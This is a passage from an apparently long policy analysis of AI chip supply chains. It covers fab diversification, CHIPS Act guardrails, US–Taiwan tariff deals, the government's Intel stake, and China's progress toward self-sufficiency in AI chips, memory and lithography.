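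Building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany mostly shifts bargaining power among states that already cooperate. The Arizona site gives the US government direct authority over production that it could otherwise reach only through the foreign direct product rule. It also reduces the damage Taiwan could do by refusing an American request. TSMC designed its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, and its planned fab in Dresden, Germany, to make chips for cars and industrial equipment using older processes. These fabs help Japanese and European manufacturers during a chip shortage but do little to change who controls AI chips.

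Spreading chip production across more allies can still weaken an export control, because the control works only if every country that supplies the same production step refuses to sell. Each additional ally that makes advanced processors is another government that could allow sales. The United States can reduce that risk as long as the allies' fabs depend on American tools and software.

### Concentration for monitoring, duplication for insurance

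A concentrated supply chain is also easier to monitor. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could keep the option of restraining AI development later. While only a few fabs make almost all new AI chips, inspectors could record the chips as they leave, which is much easier than finding them after companies have sold and dispersed them. Barnett therefore recommends export controls that keep chipmaking from spreading, or at least limit exports of chipmaking tools to places that would probably accept a future verification system.

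Barnett rates losing the ability to track new chip production as difficult to reverse. Fabs last for decades, and a state that has learned to run one is unlikely to lose that knowledge. A new method of making chips without giant fabs would cause the same problem. Barnett thinks such a method is unlikely in the near term because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

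The case for building fabs at home starts with the risk that China invades or blockades Taiwan, which could stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips. Existing data centres elsewhere would keep running, but their owners could no longer expand them or replace worn-out chips at the usual rate. China would lose less, because export controls already deny it many of these chips and it has been building its own industry. Supporters accept that domestic fabs cost more than Taiwanese ones and want subsidies to cover the difference, as a form of insurance.

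Subsidies insure against the loss of Taiwan only up to the capacity of the most limited production step. If fabs outside Taiwan could make 30 per cent of the world's AI processors, but packaging plants outside Taiwan could handle only 5 per cent, losing Taiwan would cut output to 5 per cent. This is a practical concern because packaging has an index of 8,100. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips made in Arizona, but the chips still needed advanced packaging in Taiwan. A government that subsidises only fabs may therefore pay for capacity that it could not use if Taiwan were lost.

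The two recommendations conflict if every state that fears for its supply builds its own industry. Each new producing state would need chipmaking tools and trained engineers, and inspectors would need its government's consent. The number of governments probably matters more than the number of fabs. Inspecting ten fabs in three willing states would take more staff than inspecting four fabs in four states, but extra staff would not help if one of the four states refused entry.

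Building fabs only in allied states, such as Taiwan, the United States and Japan, can protect against the loss of any one site while keeping the supply chain small enough to monitor. This works if the host governments admit inspectors, toolmakers keep records of where their machines go, and the allies duplicate packaging and memory production as well as fabs. Allies that want a fab mainly for jobs or prestige would also have to refrain from building one.

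But even a reliable ally may be reluctant to host inspections. Under a mutual limit, China would want to check the chips leaving Arizona, and the United States might not allow that. Building only in allied countries would also leave Chinese production unobserved, and foreign governments could not trace sales of Chinese-made tools. Barnett's minimum rule leaves the hardest judgement open, because China's acceptance of verification matters more than any other country's and is the least certain.

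### Why money alone does not create a producer

The spread of chipmaking also depends on who shares know-how. In the working paper *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024, revised February 2026), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues found no domestic chip industry outside the United States that had developed without substantial foreign technology. Firms acquired this technology through foreign investment, licences, joint research and the recruitment of engineers.

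The size of a subsidy is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that China's support for chips was comparable to other countries' relative to the size of its market. They think China has struggled to reach the technological frontier because it had less access to foreign technology than American allies such as South Korea and Taiwan.

Their economic model shows how access lowers costs. A producer's unit cost falls as its experience H grows, where

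H = 1 + own output + α × (own output of other chip generations) + µ × (other producers' output of the same generation)

All outputs are cumulative. If α is above zero, making one generation of chips helps a firm make another, and if µ is above zero, firms learn from producers abroad. The economists estimate a learning rate of around 22 per cent, which by convention means unit cost falls by that much each time experience doubles. They also find strong evidence that firms learn from producers in other countries.

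Cutting the flow of know-how hurts a newcomer far more than the leader. A hypothetical newcomer has made 1 unit of a chip generation and no other chips, while foreign producers have made 99 units. If it learns nothing from abroad, its experience is 2. If µ is 0.1, its experience is 11.9 and its unit cost is about 47 per cent lower. An established firm that has made 90 of the 100 units has an experience of 91 without foreign learning and 92 with it, so its costs hardly change.

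Goldberg and colleagues cannot tell from their data how chipmaking knowledge spreads between countries. They suspect that designers such as Nvidia, which may order from fabs in several countries, pass on what they learn, and that toolmakers do the same through better machines. Firms can refuse to share, however. The researchers use data from 2004 to 2019 and treat each country as having one chipmaker. Their estimates therefore show the value of access in a fairly open industry, but cannot show how quickly a country would learn after losing that access.

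If learning crosses borders, a subsidy in one country can also lower costs elsewhere. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that competing subsidies could raise world output and limit the power of dominant firms, although they have not yet simulated this. In Hashimzade and Sun's two-country model, competing subsidies can benefit both countries when products gain enough value from wide adoption and are complements or only weak substitutes. The subsidies waste money when the gain from wide adoption is small or the products are close substitutes. Two fabs that print the same Nvidia design make nearly identical products, so the case for duplicating them rests mainly on security.

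### What the CHIPS Act asks of its recipients

CHIPS Act subsidies come with two main restrictions, on where recipients may expand and with whom they may share technology. The Department of Commerce's final rule on these restrictions, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), took effect on 24 November 2023.

For ten years after an award, the Expansion Clawback bars the recipient and companies in its affiliated group from any significant transaction that materially expands chipmaking capacity in a "foreign country of concern". These countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An expansion is material if new cleanrooms, production lines or other space add more than 5 per cent to the capacity recorded in the funding agreement. An amendment in the Federal Register in December 2023 clarified that the restriction also covers entirely new fabs, which the original wording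 had seemed to exclude.

There are exceptions for older, or "legacy", chips. A recipient can expand an existing legacy fab by up to 10 per cent. It can also build a new one if at least 85 per cent of the output serves the host country's market. The recipient must notify the Commerce Department of any planned significant expansion in these countries, even if it believes an exception applies. The department had proposed to count any transaction of $100,000 or more as significant, but Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that the department dropped that definition from the final rule.

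The Technology Clawback bars recipients from knowingly conducting joint research with, or licensing technology to, a "foreign entity of concern" if the technology raises national security concerns. Such entities include companies under Chinese ownership, control or jurisdiction. Work already under way can continue if the funding agreement records it. The department also exempted industry standards, customer support, research within a corporate group and work needed to use outside packaging services.

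The Department of Commerce refused an exemption for joint work between toolmakers and their suppliers. Companies had argued that suppliers must test chemicals and materials on the machines that will use them. The Department replied that such work could help a country of concern make advanced chips for its military. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that knowledge spreads through this kind of contact between firms, so the refusal restricts a way of sharing knowledge that an export control on finished chips would miss.

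A recipient that breaks either condition may have to repay the whole award with interest, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding*. The deterrent therefore grows as the government pays out more of the grant. TSMC, for example, received a final award of up to $6.6 billion in November 2024, so its ten-year restriction runs until November 2034. It would have the most to lose if it expanded in China after building its American fabs and collecting the full award.

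The grant conditions aligned recipients with American controls because each firm could compare the grant with the Chinese business it would give up. They also set fairly clear limits in advance. But they bind only companies that take the money, and those companies can keep their existing Chinese fabs in case the political climate improves.

### Permissions for foreign-owned fabs in China

Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix has fabs in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes older processors in Nanjing. The October 2022 US controls on chipmaking tools threatened to cut these plants off from American equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security first gave the companies temporary permission to keep importing tools. In October 2023 it made Samsung and SK Hynix "validated end users", which let their named plants receive approved goods without a licence for each shipment. TSMC obtained the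 same status for Nanjing in 2024.

On 29 August 2025 the bureau announced that it would withdraw this status from the Korean companies' plants at the end of the year. A few days later TSMC said its Nanjing plant would lose the status too. The bureau said it intended to license what the foreign-owned fabs needed to keep operating, but not expansion or technology upgrades. Around the turn of the year it replaced the open-ended permissions with annual approvals covering 2026.

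Like the CHIPS Act condition, the new policy lets a company run an existing fab but discourages it from expanding. Under the CHIPS Act, companies accepted this limit in exchange for a grant, on terms fixed for ten years. Companies that lost validated status got no payment for the same limit, and each now depends on a new decision every year.

This gives Washington more control over Samsung and SK Hynix in the short run. It can refuse the next approval or, in principle, attach a demand to it. Seoul also has an immediate reason to avoid a dispute over other American controls, because a refusal would damage two of its largest companies. In the previous section's model, the threat of refusal lowers what the two companies would earn outside the American system.

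But an annual licence also gives a firm reason to hedge. Chipmakers order equipment well ahead and need spare parts for years. A manager in Xi'an who cannot be sure of getting American parts after December may start testing Chinese ones, even if they are worse. The Chinese toolmaker then gains a demanding customer and some of the learning that Goldberg and colleagues describe. Or the company may move production to South Korea, where it would not face this risk. The more common response will depend partly on whether Chinese toolmakers can supply machines good enough for advanced memory.

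### Chip tariffs and the bargain with Taiwan

Taiwan has an interest in remaining hard to replace as a chip supplier. Many Taiwanese call their chip industry a "silicon shield", meaning that it gives countries that need Taiwan's chips a reason to defend the island and gives China a reason not to attack fabs it also uses. Nobody knows how much protection this provides. A Chinese leader might accept the economic loss in return for control of Taiwan, and American export controls have left China with fewer Taiwanese chips to lose. But the shield could affect how quickly the United States comes to Taiwan's aid, which gives Taipei a reason to limit how much production moves abroad.

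Taiwan's interest in remaining indispensable is compatible with controls on China. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its own list of companies to which exports require a permit. Taiwan loses some customers under such controls, but it remains indispensable as long as it is the main producer. American policies that move fabs out of Taiwan are more threatening. When US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed in September 2025 that each side make half of the chips America needs, Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that Taiwan would not agree.

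On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced AI chips, including the H200. The order exempted chips for many domestic uses, such as American data centres, and left open the possibility of broader tariffs later. Without the exemptions, the tariff would have raised costs for American AI developers, because AI chips make up a large part of a server's cost. Akimitsu uses the standard rule that an increase in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If chips accounted for 60 per cent of a server's cost, a full 25 per cent tariff would raise the cost by 15 per cent.

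The following day the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would provide credit guarantees for another $250 billion. In return, the United States would cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent and let chipmakers that built American fabs import a quota of chips free of the special chip tariffs. The quota would be 2.5 times a company's planned new US capacity during construction, and 1.5 times its new capacity afterwards.

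Suppose a company plans an American fab that can process 100,000 wafers a year. During construction it can import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers without paying the chip tariff. Once the fab opens, the import quota falls to 150,000, but the company can make the other 100,000 in the United States. Its tariff-free supply to the American market stays at 250,000, of which 40 per cent is now domestic. The quota thus rewards companies for moving production to the United States while letting them import chips tariff-free during construction.

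The deal aligned Taiwanese chipmakers with American industrial policy, because investing became the cheapest way to keep selling. It did less to align Taiwan with export controls, since the quotas depend on where a company builds, not on how well it prevents sales to restricted buyers. The deal also gave the Taiwanese government more reason to hedge. As TSMC moves more ordinary production to Arizona, Taipei gains more by keeping the newest processes, the research engineers and much of the packaging at home. Taiwanese officials have said TSMC's most advanced technology will stay on the island.

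Such a split could suit both governments. The United States would have some insurance against a war, and Taiwan would keep the part of the industry that others cannot quickly reproduce. The split would be less stable if Washington later demanded the newest processes too, because Taiwan could then reasonably fear that further concessions would only reduce its leverage in the next negotiation.

### The American stake in Intel

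Intel, which designs processors and runs its own fabs, is the main American-owned candidate to make advanced chips for other designers. On 22 August 2025 the company announced that the US government would buy 9.9 per cent of it for $8.9 billion. The government used $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants it had not yet paid and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

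The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 per cent of the company at a fixed price if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business fell below 51 per cent. The warrant makes selling the fabs less attractive, and so protects the existence of an American-owned producer, which a grant for one factory does not.

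The stake partly changed how the government influences Intel. According to the company, the deal ended the clawback and profit-sharing provisions attached to $2.2 billion it had already received under the CHIPS Act. Clawback provisions let the government demand its money back if a recipient breaks the terms of a grant. As a shareholder, the government gains when Intel earns more, wherever the revenue comes from. Export law still binds Intel, but the government now loses money on its shares if the export controls it writes reduce Intel's profits.

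The purchase gave Intel a reason to stay close to the US government, which had become a major shareholder as well as its regulator. In August 2025, Intel warned investors that government ownership could harm its business abroad, which had provided 76 per cent of its revenue the previous year. A foreign government worried about American pressure may prefer a supplier that the US government does not partly own.

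Samsung and TSMC have another reason to be cautious, because the US government decides whether their Chinese fabs can receive American tools, sets the tariffs on their chips and now owns part of their competitor Intel. Even if officials keep these roles separate, neither company can easily tell whether a licence was refused to protect national security or to help Intel. The South Korean and Taiwanese governments may therefore want clearer written limits on American discretion before they agree to broader controls.

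## China's drive to make its own AI chips

The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the American export controls of October 2022. Critics of the controls often argue that denying China chips pushes it to make its own, but testing that claim requires knowing what China would have done without them.

### An aim older than the controls

In September 2014 the Chinese government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, to buy stakes in chip companies. The first phase raised about 139 billion yuan, and a second phase in October 2019 raised about 204 billion. The third phase, in May 2024, raised about 343 billion, roughly the same as the first two combined, so about half the fund's capital predates the export controls. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan issued in May 2015, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40 per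 cent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025.

Some of the early funding went to projects that failed. Hongxin, a chipmaker in Wuhan, announced a project worth more than 100 billion yuan but collapsed without producing a chip. SMIC did better, and in July 2022, three months before the controls, analysts found that it was already selling a chip made on a 7-nanometre-class process. SMIC made the chip without an EUV machine, because the Dutch government never licensed delivery of the one it had ordered from ASML in 2018.

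China's fear of being cut off from foreign technology began before 2022. In April 2018, the United States barred the telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts, and ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. The United States lifted the ban after a settlement, but it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and extended the foreign direct product rule to the company in 2020. TSMC, which had made Huawei's first Ascend 910 chips, stopped supplying Huawei that September.

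By the end of 2020, Huawei's estimate of q, the chance of a cutoff in the build-at-home inequality, was close to 1. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had less to fear because they could buy Nvidia's best chips until October 2022 and slower versions for a year afterwards. The 2022 controls therefore probably changed private chip buyers' plans more than the state's aims.

### Funds, purchasing rules and guidance

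Besides the third phase of the Big Fund, Beijing has created funds for AI and other technology. Liberal.gr's *Κίνα*, which relays a July 2025 analysis by the investment firm Bernstein, mentions a state investment fund of $138 billion and a national AI fund of $8.2 billion. Neither is reserved for chips, so adding them to the Big Fund would overstate what China spends on chipmaking.

Purchasing rules may matter more than the funds, because they bring customers to new suppliers. In 2025, officials reportedly told chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese toolmakers. The government has not published this rule, and officials reportedly relax it for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are often unavailable.

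Beijing also steers which chips companies buy. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*, from November 2025, reports that Beijing informally told large technology companies to avoid Nvidia. Officials at the industry ministry believed that Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's for inference, which means running models after training. Subsidised electricity helps by letting companies run less efficient chips without losing their cost advantage. The same month, officials reportedly barred foreign AI chips from data centres with state funding and ordered projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove any they had installed.

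A year later, Beijing was turning away chips that Washington was willing to sell. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites a Reuters report of 5 November 2026 that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s to enter from Hong Kong. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. US restrictions on chip sales therefore explain only part of Nvidia's decline in China.

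### Output and quality

Counts of Chinese AI chips differ partly because some analysts count finished chips and others count dies, the rectangles of silicon cut from a wafer. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two dies in one package. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. Treating the die figure as a count of finished chips would greatly overstate Huawei's planned output.

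Production and shipment figures for Huawei's AI chips in 2025 agree closely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) estimated in September that Huawei would produce 805,000 Ascend chips that year. According to shipment figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, Huawei shipped 812,000 of the four million AI processors that reached Chinese buyers, or about a fifth, while Nvidia supplied 2.2 million.

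Huawei shipped another 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC, reported in World Journal's *瑞銀：中國算力大爆發 國產AI晶片市占2028年上看88％*. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from that year's total leaves about 512,000 for the second half of 2025, so shipments grew by only 12 per cent over the next six months. The slow growth may reflect a lack of capacity, but Huawei was also switching to a new chip, the Ascend 950PR. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported in May 2026 that the company planned to make roughly 750,000 of these during the year, mostly in the second half.

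Each of these chips is much less powerful than Nvidia's best. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that an Ascend 950 has about half the performance of an Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022. Analysts often use the H100 as a unit of compute, so 750,000 of the new chips count as about 375,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei's compute output in 2026 to be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. It also expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to grow, with Nvidia's having about 17.5 times the performance of Huawei's in 2027.

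The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, got a similar result in *China's AI Chip Deficit* by deliberately assuming high production. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. On those assumptions, the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would be 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The 2025 production figure, which the Council described as double the highest public estimate, turned out to be about right. The 2026 figure looks too high after Huawei made 572,000 chips in the first half of the year, so the 4 per cent estimate is probably too high as well.

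Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out the other Chinese chipmakers, which together shipped about as many processors as Huawei did in 2025. Doubling Huawei's 4 per cent to include them would still give only 8 per cent. But Nvidia supplies the whole world, so the ratio is a better measure of China's weight as a producer than of how much compute Chinese developers have.

Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking many of them. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told The Straits Times that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system can rival Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 on some measures. The Huawei system has 384 processors and the Nvidia system has 72. Huawei's system costs $8 million, which is too expensive for smaller developers, and each one uses up chips that are already scarce.

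Software is another handicap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training while they can get them. Some are now training on Chinese chips anyway. Alibaba said on 19 November 2026 that it was training its next Qwen model on chips it designed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*. DeepSeek is training its V5 model on Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. If V5 succeeds, the ministry's old distinction between inference and training will matter less, and the main constraint will be the number of chips.

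### Lithography

SMIC makes the 950PR with immersion DUV machines. These machines cannot print the finest patterns in a single exposure, so SMIC splits them across several exposures that must line up almost perfectly. The extra steps take machine time and create more chances for defects.

Defects do the most harm to large chips. A standard estimate of yield, the share of dies that work, is

yield = e^(−A × D)

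where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The table uses hypothetical values.

| Die area | Yield at D = 0.1 | Yield at D = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm², a phone processor | 90% | 74% |
| 6 cm², a large AI chip | 55% | 17% |

A manufacturing process that works well enough for phone chips can be wasteful for AI chips. This is one reason the 7-nanometre-class phone processor that Huawei released in 2023 was weak evidence that China could mass-produce AI chips.

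Forecasts and goals for China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ widely. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated in March 2026 that China had processed about 8,000 wafers a month at 12 nanometres or below in 2025. According to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI*, the bank expects 20,000 a month in 2027, 42,000 in 2028 and 50,000 in 2030, with a yield of about 50 per cent by then. Tom's Hardware reports a higher goal for SMIC of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres within two years and 500,000 by 2030. The 2030 goal is ten times the bank's forecast, and SMIC would need many more lithography machines to reach it.

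In the longer run, China could build its own EUV lithography machines. A team in Shenzhen reportedly completed a prototype in early 2025 that could generate EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Morgan Stanley still lists DUV technology and equipment for high-bandwidth memory among the things China gets from abroad.

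### High-bandwidth memory

SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that memory limited Huawei more than lithography did, because China could make more processor dies than it had memory for. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has eight or more thin memory dies joined by thousands of vertical connections, and one bad joint can ruin the stack. If a maker joins each layer successfully 95 per cent of the time, 66 per cent of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 54 per cent of twelve-layer stacks will.

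China's main candidate to supply HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of Hefei, which makes DRAM, the type of memory stacked to make HBM. China's other large memory company, YMTC of Wuhan, specialises in flash memory for storage. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Samsung had shipped large quantities before the ban took effect. SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run short by the end of 2025. Ascend production would then fall to about 300,000 in 2026, unless smuggling or faster production at CXMT filled the gap.

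Production did not fall that way, since Huawei shipped nearly twice that number in the first half of 2026 alone. The stock may have been larger than SemiAnalysis thought, or one of its two exceptions may have occurred. Huawei had also announced in September 2025 that the 950 series would use memory of its own design. Shipment counts cannot show which of these mattered most, but the episode is a reason not to treat any single bottleneck as a fixed limit on production.

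Epoch AI still considers HBM the main bottleneck. It estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its compute output would stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The current figure is just under 4 per cent, which suggests that much of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory. Many of its processors are also foreign-made. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had acquired more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, some of them despite the export controls. An Ascend chip sold in 2025 could therefore count as domestic even if it contained Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory.

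### What a 90 per cent share would mean

According to a widely repeated forecast, Chinese suppliers will meet up to 90 per cent of the country's demand for AI chips by 2028. The closest forecast from a named source is by the Swiss bank UBS, which in November 2026 predicted 88 per cent for 2028. But the UBS figure is a share of the chips that companies manage to buy, not of the chips they want. World Journal reported that, in the same forecast, shipments of Chinese chips would reach 5.5 million in 2028 and still fall 20 to 30 per cent short of demand. If read simply, this means Chinese chips would meet 70 to 80 per cent of demand that year.

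| Forecaster | Date | What the figure measures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | March 2026 | Self-sufficiency in AI processors | 76% in 2030 |
| TrendForce | 2026 | Chinese share of high-end AI chip sales in China | Nearly 90% in 2026 |
| UBS | November 2026 | Chinese share of the AI chip market in China | 88% in 2028 |
| JPMorgan | November 2026 | Share of AI infrastructure demand met by Chinese chips | 80% in 2028 |

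Chinese companies' share of the domestic market can rise without any increase in their production if foreign sales fall. In 2025 they supplied about 1.65 million of the four million AI processors sold in China, or 41 per cent. If they had supplied the same number but foreign sales had been 200,000 instead of 2.35 million, their share would have been 89 per cent, and China would have had less than half as many new processors. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, expects Chinese shipments to grow by more than 83 per cent in 2026, but Tom's Hardware asks whether that will be enough to replace the lost imports.

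TrendForce's figure also conflicts with IDC data for the first half of the year, which put the domestic share at about 64 per cent, according to World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia processors in those six months, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May that the company's share was zero. Unofficial imports and the range of chips each firm includes may each account for some of the difference.

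The American bank JPMorgan is the only source in the table that describes its figure as a share of demand. According to UDN's *美收緊晶片出口管制 摩根大通估2028年陸產AI晶片自供率達8成*, the bank expects Chinese companies to supply about two million AI chips in 2026, three million in 2027 and five million in 2028, raising their share of demand from about 40 per cent in 2025 to 80 per cent in 2028. Its 2025 figure is nearly identical to IDC's 41 per cent share of shipments, so JPMorgan may be counting only the chips buyers obtained as demand, leaving out any others they wanted.

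Measured in compute, China looks much more dependent on US-designed chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, forecast in October 2026 that the compute available to Chinese companies would grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million during 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that US-designed chips would provide about 65 per cent of that 8.8 million, leaving roughly 3.1 million from Chinese designs. The forecast includes smuggled chips and rented foreign compute, so its total is probably too high after the November 2026 rule on remote access.

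China's current stock of AI computing power is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. China's self-sufficiency is therefore hard to measure, because nobody outside the country, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows the total well.

### Separating the controls from everything else

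Chinese chip production has grown as American controls have tightened. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, an October 2025 essay from Hugging Face, which hosts many open AI models, calls this a correlation and suggests that uncertain access to chips drove Chinese companies to innovate. The essay compares the timing of events and has no control group.

The timing of Chinese chipmakers' growth is weak evidence that American export controls caused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls of 7 October 2022, and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. Chinese chipmakers would have gained customers even if Washington had done nothing. In 2025, Beijing tightened its purchasing rules as Washington tightened its controls. To isolate the effect of a control, a researcher would have to compare companies or products it affected with similar ones it did not, over a period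 when both received comparable Chinese subsidies. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because Beijing tends to subsidize whatever Washington restricts.

The response to the November 2026 rule is somewhat better evidence, because the rule came suddenly and companies reacted within days. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and was considering moving up to half its budget for buying and renting them, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried on 2 December as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Huawei would remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier, and some of the money might go to Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs.

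This is direct evidence that a control can change which supplier companies choose. But it covers only three companies, relies on anonymous sources and concerns plans the companies had not settled. Not all the money would go to Chinese chipmakers, either. Three of the sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026.

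The effect on AI research seems negative so far. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba told The Wall Street Journal that compute shortages had repeatedly slowed their work over the previous year. After the November rule, Moonshot warned that its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. Companies that want the controls relaxed have a reason to emphasise such delays, though admitting them also deters investors and customers.

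### Guaranteed customers and lost years

The controls arguably helped Chinese chipmakers by increasing demand for their chips. A new chip needs customers who will put up with its faults and write software for it, and few Chinese companies would have done so while they could buy Nvidia's. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reported that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thanked President Trump in an interview.

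The argument that the controls delayed China's chipmaking is based on short supply. SMIC was operating at 98 per cent of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The Wall Street Journal put China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. The November rule also hurt Chinese designers that relied on foreign fabs. TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders and steered the designers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far too old for competitive AI chips.

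Both accounts can be true, because controls on chips send Chinese buyers to Huawei, while controls on chipmaking tools limit how much Huawei can sell them. When fabs are full, more orders mostly raise prices, and the price of Huawei's 950PR reportedly rose by about 20 per cent in 2026. The higher revenue can pay for research and new fabs, but those take years to produce chips and need tools that may be under control. Restricting chips but not tools would give Chinese chipmakers more customers without slowing their efforts to expand production.

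It is harder to say what Beijing would have done if Washington had kept selling chips to China. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, argues that Chinese leaders had already decided against depending on foreign technology. The funds of 2014 and 2019 support his view, as does Beijing's refusal of H200s. But a state can want self-sufficiency for decades without getting its companies to buy domestic chips. Alibaba and Tencent kept buying Nvidia chips for as long as they could, and each new American restriction has made it easier for Beijing to persuade them to stop. An adviser to the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the curbs gave China a "window period" in which to grow.

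As of 2026, the available evidence suggests that export controls have strengthened China's existing drive to make its own AI chips, but that limits on chipmaking tools have so far reduced output more than the captive market for domestic chips has increased it. Sastry and colleagues listed incentives for "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance in 2024. That risk grows with time, because fabs and toolmakers that begin work today will add little before the end of the decade.

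### Self-sufficiency and the appeal of negotiated limits

As long as China depends on foreign chips, tools and memory, it has a reason to seek relief from supplier countries' export controls, and Washington can offer to ease its own. But China has little to offer in return because of that dependence. It could promise to restrain its AI developers, but Washington might see no reason to make concessions for this when a chip shortage already restrains them. Beijing would also suspect that an agreement was meant to keep China behind permanently.

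At this stage, China's willingness to accept a limit on AI compute depends heavily on the form of the limit. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China for training AI. The same absolute cap on both countries would constrain the United States long before it constrained China, so China should favor it. A freeze on new capacity would preserve the 16-fold gap, so China would probably refuse it.

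If the bank forecasts are roughly right, by 2028 China will make most of the AI chips it buys but still import some of the tools and materials for making them. Its bargaining position would then be stronger, because it could offer to limit output that Washington could no longer prevent. It would also still have reason to make concessions in return for better lithography machines or memory. This period may offer the best chance of an agreement, provided that each side expects the other to keep it. Chinese planners who remember the US restrictions on ZTE and Huawei would want more than another change in licensing policy. They would probably keep building domestic tools even under an agreement, and American officials could see this as preparation for leaving it.

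With a fully independent supply chain, including its own lithography machines, China would no longer need relief from export controls. It would also have the most to offer in a negotiation, because the United States could slow Chinese AI only with China's consent. Whether Beijing agreed to a limit would then depend on how much it wanted the United States to limit its own AI, for instance because it feared an accident or wanted to avoid the cost of an arms race.

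Expectations about these stages affect bargaining before China reaches them. Chinese leaders have reason to wait if they believe that full independence is five years away and will strengthen their bargaining position. They have less reason to wait if they accept Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. American officials, by contrast, have an incentive to bargain early.

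## Export revenue and the decision to sell to China

As long as Chinese companies want foreign AI chips, the United States can make money by selling them or try to gain security by withholding them. Nvidia argues that selling is also better for security, because it keeps American chipmakers ahead and their Chinese competitors small. The Trump administration partly accepted this argument in 2025 and 2026. It allowed sales of some chips, refused others and asked for a share of the revenue.

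### Research money and scarce chips

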